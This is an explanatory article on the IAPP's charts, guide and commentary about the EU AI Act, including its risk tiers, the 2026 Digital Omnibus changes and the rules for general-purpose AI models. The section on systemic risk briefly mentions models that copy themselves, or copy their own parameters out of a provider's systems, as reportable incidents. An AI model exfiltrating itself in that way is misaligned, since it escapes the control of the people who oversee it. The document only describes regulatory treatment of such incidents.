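# The IAPP's guidance and analysis on the EU AI Act

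## What the IAPP is and what the EU AI Act regulates

The IAPP, formerly the International Association of Privacy Professionals, is an association for people who work in privacy, AI governance and cybersecurity law. It was founded in 2000 and has its headquarters in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, and an office in Brussels. It has published timelines, charts, legal walkthroughs, news and opinion about the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) since the law was being negotiated. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It has more than a hundred articles and a set of annexes, and privacy officers who have to advise their employers on it often start by reading an explanation from the IAPP or another source.

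### Who pays for the guidance

The IAPP describes itself as a "policy neutral, not-for-profit" association and reports more than 100,000 professionals, over 160 local chapters and members in 155 countries. Its pitch to organisations gives a lower figure of 90,000 members, along with more than 1,400 member organisations, so the 100,000 is best treated as approximate. Membership has grown either way, since Grant Thornton's *IAPP (The International Association of Privacy Professionals)*, an undated and evidently older background sheet, put it at more than 45,000.

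The IAPP is a not-for-profit that US tax law classes as a business league, the category for chambers of commerce and similar bodies, and donations to it are not tax-deductible. ProPublica's *International Association Of Privacy Professionals*, a digest of the association's US tax filings, shows that it ran a surplus in 2024, with revenue of $71.3 million and spending of $60.1 million. None of that revenue came from donations or grants. About 89 per cent came from selling services, and nearly all the rest came from investments and sales of assets.

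The IAPP's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* gives a finer breakdown for 2022. Training and certification brought in $18.9 million, events $18.7 million, membership dues $12.9 million, and advertising and publications $3.1 million. Training, certification and events therefore made up nearly two-thirds of the year's $58.3 million in revenue, and dues less than a quarter. On the same form, the IAPP reported having no members with the power to elect its board.

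New laws are good for this kind of business. The IAPP's income from services rose from $14.5 million in 2016 to $41.3 million in 2018, according to ProPublica. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in 2018, though other factors may have contributed to the growth. The IAPP gains from rules that professionals need help with, but nothing in the accounts suggests that it gains more from strict rules than from lenient ones. That incentive is worth remembering when an IAPP article stresses how complex the AI Act is, although the Act is complex by anyone's account.

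The guidance supports the IAPP's paid services in small ways. The IAPP sells a certificate for AI governance work, the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional, alongside its older privacy certificates, and holders of these certificates must earn continuing-education credits to keep them. They can earn credits by reading *The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus*, a 2026 infographic by Fazlioglu, the IAPP's principal researcher for privacy law and policy, or the weekly column from the Brussels office. Membership brings discounts on training and conferences, as well as what the IAPP calls an "expansive library of members-only content".

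That library holds much of the longer writing on the Act. The main work in it is a ten-part legal guide, which Chaudhry, Casovan and Jones introduce in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The introduction is labeled "member", but anyone can read its summaries of the ten parts. *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, an overview of EU law and policy on AI by Roccia, Pliauškaitė and colleagues, has the same label. Some pieces are only partly open. Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lets every visitor read a list of the main changes that the EU made to the Act in 2026, but the open text stops just as it reaches the new deadlines. The infographic, which has no member label, covers those deadlines. Non-members can therefore usually learn what the law requires in outline, but have to pay for the reasoning and detail.

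The IAPP's *Group Membership* for government agencies and not-for-profit bodies starts at $1,000 for ten employees.

### Who writes it, and what "policy neutral" means

IAPP staff write much of the shorter material. Andrew Folks wrote the introductory chart *EU AI Act* (2024) while holding a Westin Fellowship, a research post at the IAPP. Laura Pliauškaitė and Isabelle Roccia, who work for the IAPP in Brussels, wrote *Governance*, the part of the ten-part guide that covers enforcement bodies. Outside lawyers wrote other parts of the guide. *IAPP Publishes EU Digital Laws Report 2025* (Piou, 2025) describes a 75-page comparison of six EU digital laws, including the AI Act, written by people from law firms, universities and a bank.

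The IAPP does much of its AI work through its AI Governance Center, which it launched in 2023. Ashley Casovan, previously director of the Responsible AI Institute, became the center's first managing director that October (IAPP, 2023). When Tech Brew (2023) interviewed the IAPP's president, Trevor Hughes, that May, the center's advisory board included the privacy chiefs of Google, IBM and eBay, and Hughes expected its members to weigh in on training and certification. The current board has eighteen members, according to the IAPP's *AI governance* page. Eight work for companies, including OpenAI, Cohere, Adobe and Oracle. Others come from universities and law firms, and two come from public authorities, one in the United States and one in Singapore, but none come from an EU regulator.

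Some of the center's advisers work for OpenAI and Cohere, which develop the kind of AI model to which the Act devotes a chapter and so have a direct stake in how people read the law. Suppliers of compliance software also have an interest. Transcend, which sells data-governance technology, announced in CIO Influence's *Transcend Joins as Foundational Supporter to the IAPP's AI Governance Center* that it had become the center's first top-tier supporter and would contribute its expertise. Given these ties, the questions the IAPP hears first are likely to come mostly from organisations that must comply with the Act. People affected by an AI system's decisions have less access. None of this shows that any company has distorted a particular chart or article.

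The IAPP responds to such worries by pointing to its neutrality. The plainest definition of this is in the Grant Thornton sheet, which states that the association does not advocate or lobby for any policy position on privacy. On its tax return for 2022, the IAPP left the line for payments to outside lobbyists blank, which is consistent with that definition, though the line would not show lobbying by its own staff.

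The IAPP promises neutrality in this sense for the institution, but not for each author. In an editor's note above its Brussels column, it says that it publishes opinion pieces "to enable our members to hear a broad spectrum of views". The note appeared in June 2026 above *A view from Brussels* by Roccia, who heads the Brussels office. Roccia mostly reported what an official of the EU's data protection board had said about forthcoming guidelines, and closed with a company compliance officer's remark that "the balance isn't quite right yet" between checking AI for bias and protecting sensitive data. That is a mild view, but the IAPP still labels it as opinion.

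Roccia's career is typical of the field. According to the IAPP's *Isabelle Roccia, CIPP/E*, Roccia was previously a policy director at BSA, a trade association of software companies, and before that an adviser at the US Mission to the EU. Roccia now keeps members informed and advises on the IAPP's "market expansion" in Europe.

### What the Act regulates

The AI Act is a product-safety law that also aims to protect fundamental rights. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and its rules grow stricter as the risk rises. The 2026 amendments keep that design, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

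Official explainers usually draw the Act's risk categories as a pyramid, which the Council of the EU divides into four levels. The top level contains practices that the Act prohibits, such as social scoring and, since the 2026 changes, apps that make nude images of people without their consent. The next level contains high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as recruitment or loan decisions (Annex III lists these uses), or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I lists the product laws). Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation, make human oversight possible and show that their systems comply with the rules.

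A third level carries transparency duties. Chatbot users must be able to know that they are dealing with a machine, and certain AI-generated content must be marked. Everything else, including spam filters and most video games, falls into the lowest level, which carries no specific duties. In *Risk levels*, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur places the "vast majority" of AI applications among those with few or no rules.

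One AI system can be subject to both the high-risk duties and the transparency duties, as Folks notes in the IAPP's chart. A recruitment tool that interviews applicants by chat would be an example. The pyramid is misleading here because it suggests that each system belongs to only one tier.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter, outside the risk pyramid, because they have no single use by which to classify them. These models can perform a wide range of tasks competently, and other companies can build them into many different systems. Providers of the most capable models, those that carry "systemic risk", have extra duties.

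Throughout, the Act distinguishes between the duties of providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applications and a supermarket chain uses it to hire, the firm is the provider and has most of the high-risk duties, while the chain is the deployer and has fewer. If the chain instead commissions the program from a contractor and uses it under its own name, the chain is both the provider and the deployer.

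The Act covers providers anywhere in the world that place a system on the EU market, as well as providers and deployers outside the EU whose system's output is used there. It does not cover AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, AI for scientific research alone, or people who use AI in their private lives.

The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models with fines, as its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* had announced. In Folks's summary, the maximum fines are 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices, and 3 per cent or €15 million for most other violations. Anyone who believes somebody has broken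 the Act can complain to a national authority, but the Act itself provides no damages.

Different parts of the Act apply from different dates to give organisations time to prepare, and the legislators have since changed some of those dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Among other amendments, it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as set out in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council of the EU said that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made the burden heavier than they had expected. Fazlioglu judges that the amendments left the Act's overall structure intact, and the amended text supports this. Guidance from 2024 is therefore still broadly sound on the risk classes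 but out of date on the deadlines.

### Law, official guidance and private explanation

The EU AI Act is a regulation, so it directly binds the people and organisations it addresses in every member state. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act are not binding, but the Commission describes those on general-purpose AI models as its own interpretation of the Act, which will guide its enforcement. A company that departs from them does not break the law by doing so, but it risks a dispute with the Commission, which can fine it. According to LexisNexis' *Commission issues Guidelines on prohibited AI practices under AI Act*, the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines on prohibited practices that the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means.

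The IAPP is a private body, so its explanations of the Act have no official standing, but one article it published makes a decent case that the Commission's official guidelines are wrong about an example. The Act prohibits AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour and so causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. To illustrate this, the guidelines describe a computer game with a headset that reads brain activity, where AI secretly trains the player's brain to reveal things like bank details. In the IAPP article, Nora Santalu, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, objects that the research probably behind this example didn't involve training anyone's brain. In that research, hackers would watch a person's brainwaves while the person typed a password and learn which signal went with which movement. Santalu compares this to a hidden camera. It is theft of information and a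 serious security problem, but it doesn't distort anyone's behaviour, so the prohibition would probably not apply.

The objection is persuasive on the wording of the ban, as long as Santalu has identified the right research. But a headset maker could not rely on it alone, because a regulator might follow the Commission's example and only a court could settle the matter. The IAPP would not take responsibility for the article's accuracy either, because its *AI use policy for contributors* (August 2026 version) makes outside authors "solely responsible" for the accuracy of what they contribute, even after the IAPP has reviewed and accepted it.

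The IAPP disclaims any warranty of accuracy for its own charts and adds, "Nothing herein should be construed as legal advice." This is standard language, but the chart that carries it contains a good reason to take it seriously. In the row on which organisations the Act covers, Folks lists providers, importers and distributors but omits deployers, who appear only further down, under particular duties. Article 2 of the Act expressly names deployers. An employer who read only that row might conclude that the Act did not cover businesses that merely use AI, even though the employer would still have a deployer's duties.

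## Timelines, charts and the ten-part guide to obligations

The IAPP's charts and look-up tools show which articles of the AI Act apply to whom and from when, and its ten-part guide explains what companies must do to comply. Most of this material dates from 2024, before the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus took effect three days after its publication and six days before the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

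### Charts and look-up tools

Folks's chart, "EU AI Act: 101", summarizes the whole Act in four pages. The first page gives the Act's aims and dates, and a table then covers scope, risk levels, requirements, penalties and the further rules that the European Commission can make. A chart this short has to leave things out. As examples of high-risk systems, Folks names profiling, medical devices, vehicles, emotion recognition, law enforcement and credit scoring, but not recruitment, which the Act also lists. A personnel manager reading the chart could easily miss that the Act covers recruitment systems.

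A separate infographic, *EU AI Act: Next Steps for Implementation*, by Joe Jones and Laura Pliauškaitė, covers the dates. Readers of any such timeline need to know that an EU regulation "enters into force" when it becomes law, but its duties bind only from their dates of "application", which may come years later. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) defines "applicable" as enforceable by a regulator. That definition fits most of the Act, but not the rules for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply a year before the Commission could enforce them.

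Fazlioglu's *EU AI Act Compliance Matrix* sorts the Act's articles by the kind of organisation they bind and by whether they concern high-risk AI systems, AI systems in general or general-purpose AI models. It covers providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. An importer is an EU company that first places a non-EU company's system on the EU market, a distributor makes the system available further down the supply chain, and an authorised representative acts in the EU for a provider outside it. The matrix is only an index, so a distributor can use it to find the relevant articles quickly but still has to read them.

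*EU AI Act Stakeholder Map* (Pliauškaitė, 2024) shows the bodies involved in a diagram and lists each one's role and powers, based on the text the European Parliament adopted that March. In each member state, market surveillance authorities investigate AI systems, while notifying authorities appoint and oversee the "notified bodies" that assess some high-risk systems before sale. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can also demand a system's documentation.

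Pliauškaitė's *EU AI Act Regulatory Directory* lists national authorities by country. Each entry shows whether the government has formally designated an authority, has only proposed one, or has not officially identified any. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate theirs, and some missed the deadline. The directory reflects public information from early January 2026, so a company should check an entry with the government concerned.

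In the newest tool, a 2026 infographic, Fazlioglu compares the original Act with the amended one and shows whom each change affects and when. The infographic is the place to start for anyone who learned the Act from 2024 material.

### The ten-part guide

The IAPP published the guide between July and November 2024. Chaudhry and colleagues describe it as translating the Act's provisions "into actionable terms". The guide starts with definitions and scope, then covers risk classes and the duties of providers, other companies and suppliers of general-purpose models. Later parts deal with supervisory bodies, assurance, monitoring after sale, other EU digital laws and the GDPR.

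Olivier Proust of Fieldfisher and Victoria Hordern of Digiphile wrote the part on deployers and importers, and Nils Hullen, a legal director at the publisher Springer Nature, wrote the one on the GDPR. Ashley Casovan of the IAPP wrote about assurance with Osman Gazi Güçlütürk of Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software. In their part of Chaudhry and colleagues' series, they describe assurance as "a broader and deeper evaluation" than compliance. Holistic AI sells something close to this, but the distinction is fair because a company can hold every required document for a system that works badly.

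The guide's method is clearest in the part on providers of high-risk systems, which goes through Articles 8 to 22 one at a time, summarising each and then setting out its "operational implications". Article 9, for instance, requires a risk-management system. In practice, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, choose measures against them, and test the system to find which work best. The provider must keep doing this for as long as the system is in use.

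Other articles involve smaller tasks. Article 18 calls for storing key documents securely for ten years, and Article 19 for keeping the system's logs for at least six months. For Article 21, on cooperation with authorities, Chaudhry and colleagues suggest training staff to recognise an official request. An annex sorts the articles into organisational, documentation, system-design and regulatory work, so that a manager can see which to give to engineers and which to lawyers.

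Some of these tasks are the guide's advice rather than legal requirements. The Act requires a provider to evaluate risks that emerge once customers use the system. The guide adds that contracts should oblige deployers to report on the system's performance. This is sensible because a provider may otherwise hear nothing, but omitting such a clause does not in itself breach the Act. The guide also points out an uncertainty about sensitive personal data. Providers may use this data to detect bias only if no other party processes it, which on a strict reading could stop them from hiring a contractor for the work.

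Hullen (2024), in *Leveraging GDPR compliance*, picks out two of a deployer's duties under Article 26. The deployer must make sure the data it feeds into the system is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose, and assign oversight to someone with the competence, training and authority to do it. Both duties depend on the provider, which must supply clear instructions and build in the means of oversight.

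The overview of Chaudhry and colleagues' series and the part by Proust and Hordern both wrongly place these duties in "Chapter II, Section 3" of the AI Act. The duties are in Chapter III, while Chapter II contains the prohibitions.

On governance, Pliauškaitė and Roccia point out that the Act refers sometimes to the Commission and sometimes to the AI Office, although the Office is part of the Commission. They blame hurried drafting before the summer recess. They also find the relationship between the authorities "somewhat unclear", which could cause trouble when two of them have a claim to the same case. For most companies, the market surveillance authority matters most. It handles complaints, collects reports of serious incidents and can take a system off its national market. If another country's authority objects, the Commission decides whether the measure stands across the EU.

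Governments chose these authorities in different ways. By September 2024, Denmark had appointed its Agency for Digital Government and Spain had created a new agency, while Italy's data protection authority had volunteered. In *Regulatory implementation and application alongside EU digital strategy*, Roccia and Armingaud (2024) thought no existing type of authority was a perfect fit. Data protection authorities had already investigated AI under the GDPR, but many AI systems process no personal data, and those authorities had little experience of product safety. Roccia and Armingaud expected countries to interpret the Act differently as a result.

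### Reusing GDPR work

Most privacy professionals in Europe already run a GDPR programme, and Hullen proposes building on it. A company can add its AI systems, models and the data behind them to its inventory of the personal data it processes. A data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before risky processing, can be the basis for the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. The procedure for reporting data breaches can be the model for reporting AI incidents.

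The GDPR inventory covers only processing of personal data, but the AI Act also applies to systems that use none. The data protection assessment needs extra material on AI, and Roccia and Armingaud recommend new templates that also cover matters such as bias and discrimination. They suggest that one team, or two working closely together, do both assessments so that the documents don't contradict each other.

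Incident reporting under the AI Act differs from breach reporting under the GDPR more than Hullen's short passage suggests. Under the GDPR, a company reports a breach of personal data to the data protection authority within 72 hours. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, and the Act as adopted in 2024 allowed 15 days in most cases. The events that must be reported also differ, since a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects women may cause a serious incident without leaking any data.

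Hullen compares human oversight to both the data protection officer and the GDPR right to human intervention in automated decisions. The comparison to the data protection officer is weaker, because that officer watches over how an organisation handles personal data in general, while the person who oversees a high-risk AI system has to understand that system's output and notice when it goes wrong.

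Hullen accepts that some of the Act's requirements need data engineers and data scientists. Shima Abbady and Puck van den Bosch of Bird & Bird go further in their part of Chaudhry and colleagues' series, telling readers who know the GDPR to expect "mostly important differences" because the AI Act is primarily a product-safety law. Each view is right for some readers. A deployer's duties are largely organisational, so much of its GDPR work carries over, but a provider has to prove that a product is accurate, robust and secure, and privacy offices have seldom done similar work.

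More authoritative advice may replace Hullen's. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of slides hosted by the IAPP, mentions joint guidelines that the European Data Protection Board and the Commission were drafting before the Omnibus was final. Their topics included impact assessments, bias detection and responsibility along the supply chain.

### An example: a recruitment tool from the United States

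Suppose a private employer in Ireland buys software from a US supplier to score and rank job applications. The first question is whether the software is an "AI system" under the Act. In the guide's opening part, Chaudhry and colleagues correctly quote the Act's definition, which says that a system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but their checklist below it treats adaptiveness as a requirement. The checklist would therefore wrongly exclude software that stops learning once the supplier has trained it, since the word "may" makes adaptiveness optional.

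The software is also high-risk. *Understanding and assessing risk* (Ustaran and Chaudhry, 2024) lists employment among the uses in Annex III. It adds that a listed system is not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already done, detects patterns in past decisions, or prepares for an assessment. Software that only put every CV into the same format might qualify. But these exceptions don't apply to a system that profiles people, and scoring applicants on their personal data is profiling.

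The US supplier is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A contract can't change this because the roles depend on what each party does in practice, as Chaudhry and colleagues explain. If the employer put its own name on the software and supplied it to other companies, it could become a provider as well. If an Irish reseller brought the software into the EU, the reseller would be the importer and would have to check that the supplier had completed its conformity assessment.

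The supplier has a provider's general duties on risk, data and documentation, and must also affix the CE mark, register the system in an EU database and appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The employer must provide suitable input data and competent human oversight. Article 26 also requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using the system, a duty Hullen does not mention.

This employer does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment. In Folks's summary, that duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for certain purposes, such as credit scoring or pricing life and health insurance. An Irish public hospital that bought the same software would need one. The GDPR applies to both employers, and screening applicants this way will probably require a data protection impact assessment.

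Ireland decides which authority supervises the tool, and it may not be the data protection authority. Pliauškaitė and Roccia note that the Act makes data protection authorities responsible for the systems in points 6, 7 and 8 of Annex III, which cover law enforcement, migration and justice. Employment is in point 4. If the employer is an IAPP member, it can look up the supervising authority in the IAPP's directory, and should then confirm it with the Irish government.

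Folks's July 2024 chart gives 2 August 2026 as the date the high-risk duties apply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU have since amended the law, moving the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. An employer who followed the old chart would have been ready sixteen months early, which is expensive but doesn't break the law. Doing nothing because of the delay would be worse, since the GDPR and the duty to support staff in learning about AI already apply. If the employer's software chats with applicants, its supplier has also had a transparency duty since August 2026.

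The supplier may not have to meet the high-risk rules even after December 2027. If it has lawfully sold at least one unit of the same type and model in the EU before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The employer should therefore ask when the supplier first sold this version in the EU. It should also ask for the contract to cover the documentation, because the law may not yet require the supplier to produce it.

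### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The amended dates compare with those of the 2024 chart as follows.

| Rules | Folks, July 2024 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| New prohibitions on intimate and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, except that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
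| High-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's timeline gives the same two new high-risk dates. Fazlioglu lists the delays first among the changes for providers and deployers, including the delay for "watermarking" AI-generated content. This is correct but easy to misread, because the extra four months applied only to providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026, and have now run out. A provider that launched an image generator in September 2026 had to mark its output from the first day.

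The new prohibitions are narrower than Fazlioglu's description, "the banning of AI systems" that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it sells a system that is intended to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A general image generator with adequate safeguards therefore stays legal. A deployer is liable only if it uses a system to make such material. The prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

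Most of the other changes Fazlioglu lists relax the rules. Providers and deployers of any AI system may now use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary, which the original Act allowed only for providers of high-risk systems. They must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Small and medium-sized providers may use a simpler form of quality management that was previously open only to the very smallest, and some other reliefs now extend to "small mid-caps", companies just above the small and medium-sized category. Fazlioglu also mentions greater allowances for fundamental rights impact assessments.

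The overlap with product-safety law also shrinks. The legislators removed machinery from the Act's direct scope for most purposes, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where product law already gives equivalent protection.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's list of eight changes, matches Fazlioglu's on the deadlines, the prohibitions and bias detection. It also lists the AI Office's larger role. The Office could already supervise an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider made both. It now also does so, with some exceptions, when two companies in the same group made them, and it supervises AI within very large online platforms and search engines. Pliauškaitė's 2024 map is out of date on this point.

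### How the 2024 material has aged

The IAPP has updated the web pages for the timeline and for Folks's chart to mention the Omnibus. The July 2024 PDF of the chart is still online, without a notice that its dates have changed, and a search engine can take readers straight to it, bypassing the updated page. An even older version, IAPP's *EU AI Act 101 chart*, is among the course files of a Czech university, and its list of high-risk examples omits profiling, credit scoring and recruitment. Readers who find a copy on its own can check the date in the small print before using it.

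Parts of the guide are out of date. Its account of roles and most of its tasks under Articles 8 to 22 are still correct, but its part on providers describes the old, stricter duty on AI literacy and treats machinery as an ordinary Annex I product. Hullen's article says sensitive data may be used for bias detection only in high-risk systems, which was correct in November 2024 but no longer is. The slides on the AI Act and the GDPR list that article as further reading.

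The most outdated passage is Roccia and Armingaud's October 2024 description of the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people claim compensation for damage caused by AI. They wrote that the directive "will provide individuals with recourse to compensation". Under the latest draft, courts would have presumed a company liable if it failed to monitor its AI system or used unrepresentative input data. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it that October. A rejected applicant in the Irish example would therefore have to seek compensation under the GDPR, equality law or national liability rules.

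## Explaining general-purpose AI and the Code of Practice

*Obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Lee and Chaudhry, 2024) explains the chapter of the AI Act that covers models like those behind ChatGPT. It is part five of the IAPP's ten-part guide and came out in August 2024, a year before these rules began to apply.

The IAPP's explanations start with the history of Chapter V, the part of the Act on general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not mention general-purpose AI, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. General-purpose models did not fit the proposal's risk classes, so the legislators added the chapter.

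### Models and systems

Chapter V applies to models, while most of the Act applies to systems. Lee and Chaudhry describe a model as the program that supplies a system's intelligence. People cannot use it until somebody adds other components, such as a text box. A system that contains a general-purpose model is still an ordinary AI system under the Act, and its risk class depends on its use. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on a licensed language model, the model's developer has the Chapter V duties and the bank has the high-risk duties for the tool.

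Lee and Chaudhry give the example of a self-driving car with separate models for steering, braking and fuel. The example shows that one system can contain several models, but models this narrow would not normally count as general-purpose.

Their summary of the legal definition makes a small mistake by listing training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", meaning the model learns from raw data without human labels, as a feature of every general-purpose model. The Act introduces this with the words "including where", so it is only an example. A developer who trained an equally versatile model in some other way would have the same duties.

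Lee and Chaudhry also mention, in one sentence, that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers are now arguing over this exclusion because of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Two routes to systemic risk

Lee and Chaudhry say the Act's definition of systemic risk looks circular because it refers to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. They use the Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles, to clarify the definition. The recitals mention chemical and biological risks, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves.

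A model is classed as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training has finished. Lee and Chaudhry do not explain what a provider must do on reaching the threshold, although Article 52 already covered this in 2024.

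A provider can argue that its model is an exception and carries no systemic risk, but its extra duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider cannot win by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk rather than as evidence that the risk is absent.

### What the threshold measures

A floating point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The threshold of 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros, applies to the total number of these steps used to train a model.

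To make the number easier to picture, Lee and Chaudhry compare it with the computational power of the human brain, which they put at 10^16 to 10^17 floating point operations. But computational power is a rate, so the brain figure makes sense only as operations per second. A reader who takes the two numbers at face value will conclude that the threshold is between a hundred million and a billion times greater than a brain's capacity. The proper comparison is with how long a brain would need to perform the same number of operations:

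- At 10^16 operations per second, 10^25 ÷ 10^16 = 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years.
- At 10^17 operations per second, 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or about 3 years.

On these estimates, the computation a brain has done since birth would reach the threshold roughly between nursery school and early middle age. Lee and Chaudhry warn that their comparison is crude.

Roccia and Armingaud, in part nine of the same guide, make the opposite mistake and describe the threshold itself as floating point operations "per second", a measure of a computer's performance. A developer who believed this would check how fast its computers run, but the legal threshold is based on the total number of operations they perform. Even a slow cluster can pass 10^25 operations if it runs for long enough.

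Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's total includes the computing used for the original training, for any fine-tuning before release, and for generating artificial training data that it keeps private. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to train a smaller one. The estimate must be accurate to within 30 per cent.

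### Duties and the open-source exception

Lee and Chaudhry's account of the duties is the most useful part of the article, and it still holds.

| Duty | Article | Open-source model without systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | 53 | Exempt |
| Inform companies that build the model into their systems | 53 | Exempt |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 | Applies |
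| Publish a summary of the training content | 53 | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | 54 | Exempt |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | 55 | Does not apply |

An annex to the article lists what the technical documentation must contain, including the number of parameters, the origin of the training data and the known or estimated energy consumption. Lee and Chaudhry report that providers feared the public summary would require them to reveal trade secrets.

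For the open-source exception, they say that people must be able to use and adapt the model without restriction, and that the provider must publish its parameters and information about its architecture and use. This is correct but incomplete, because many models that companies call "open" fail the test as the Commission applies it. A licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The provider also loses the exception if it charges for access or offers the model only on its own website with paid advertising. It may still prohibit particular uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights. The exception does not cover models with systemic risk, whose providers have every duty in the table.

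Lee and Chaudhry wrote that they would welcome guidance on how to report serious incidents under Article 55. The Commission has since given some, and it counts serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's systems.

### The article's closing questions

Lee and Chaudhry end with six questions for any organisation that uses general-purpose AI. The first three are whether the organisation is dealing with a model or a system, whether it is the model's provider, and whether the model carries systemic risk. The last three are whether a code of practice exists, whether the provider is outside the EU, and whether the model reached the market before 2 August 2025.

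Most organisations can stop the exercise once they have identified the provider. The bank in the example did not develop the language model, so it has no Chapter V duties and can move on to the rules for its credit-scoring tool.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model, so an improved version released in 2026 may still have the later deadline.

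The list has no question about modifying someone else's model, which many companies do by training it further on their own data. The Act's 2024 recitals mentioned modification, but the Act set no test for when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider.

### The numbers in the Commission's guidelines

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^23 operations, for example, the company becomes a provider when its own training takes more than 10^23.

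Often the company will not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is then a third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24, if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22, if it does not. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a popular free summary from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives these figures without explaining that they are only fallbacks. A company that used 5 × 10^22 operations to modify the model in the example could wrongly conclude from that summary that it had become a provider.

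The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present. A bank that trains a large language model further on its own letters to customers will almost certainly stay below it. A company that passes it has to document only its own changes, unless the original model carries systemic risk. In that case, the company also takes on all the extra duties.

The guidelines also set a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, a distinction Lee and Chaudhry could describe only qualitatively. The Commission's "indicative" criterion is that the model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That amount of training is a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk and typical of a model with about a billion parameters. A model's actual abilities can override the criterion. For example, a model that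 only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

### The Code of Practice and its critics

The guidelines help a company work out whether it has duties, and the Code of Practice sets out ways to fulfil them. Andrews covered the code's publication for the IAPP in July 2025 in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code over several drafts, starting in September 2024, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. They finished about two months late and three weeks before the rules began to apply.

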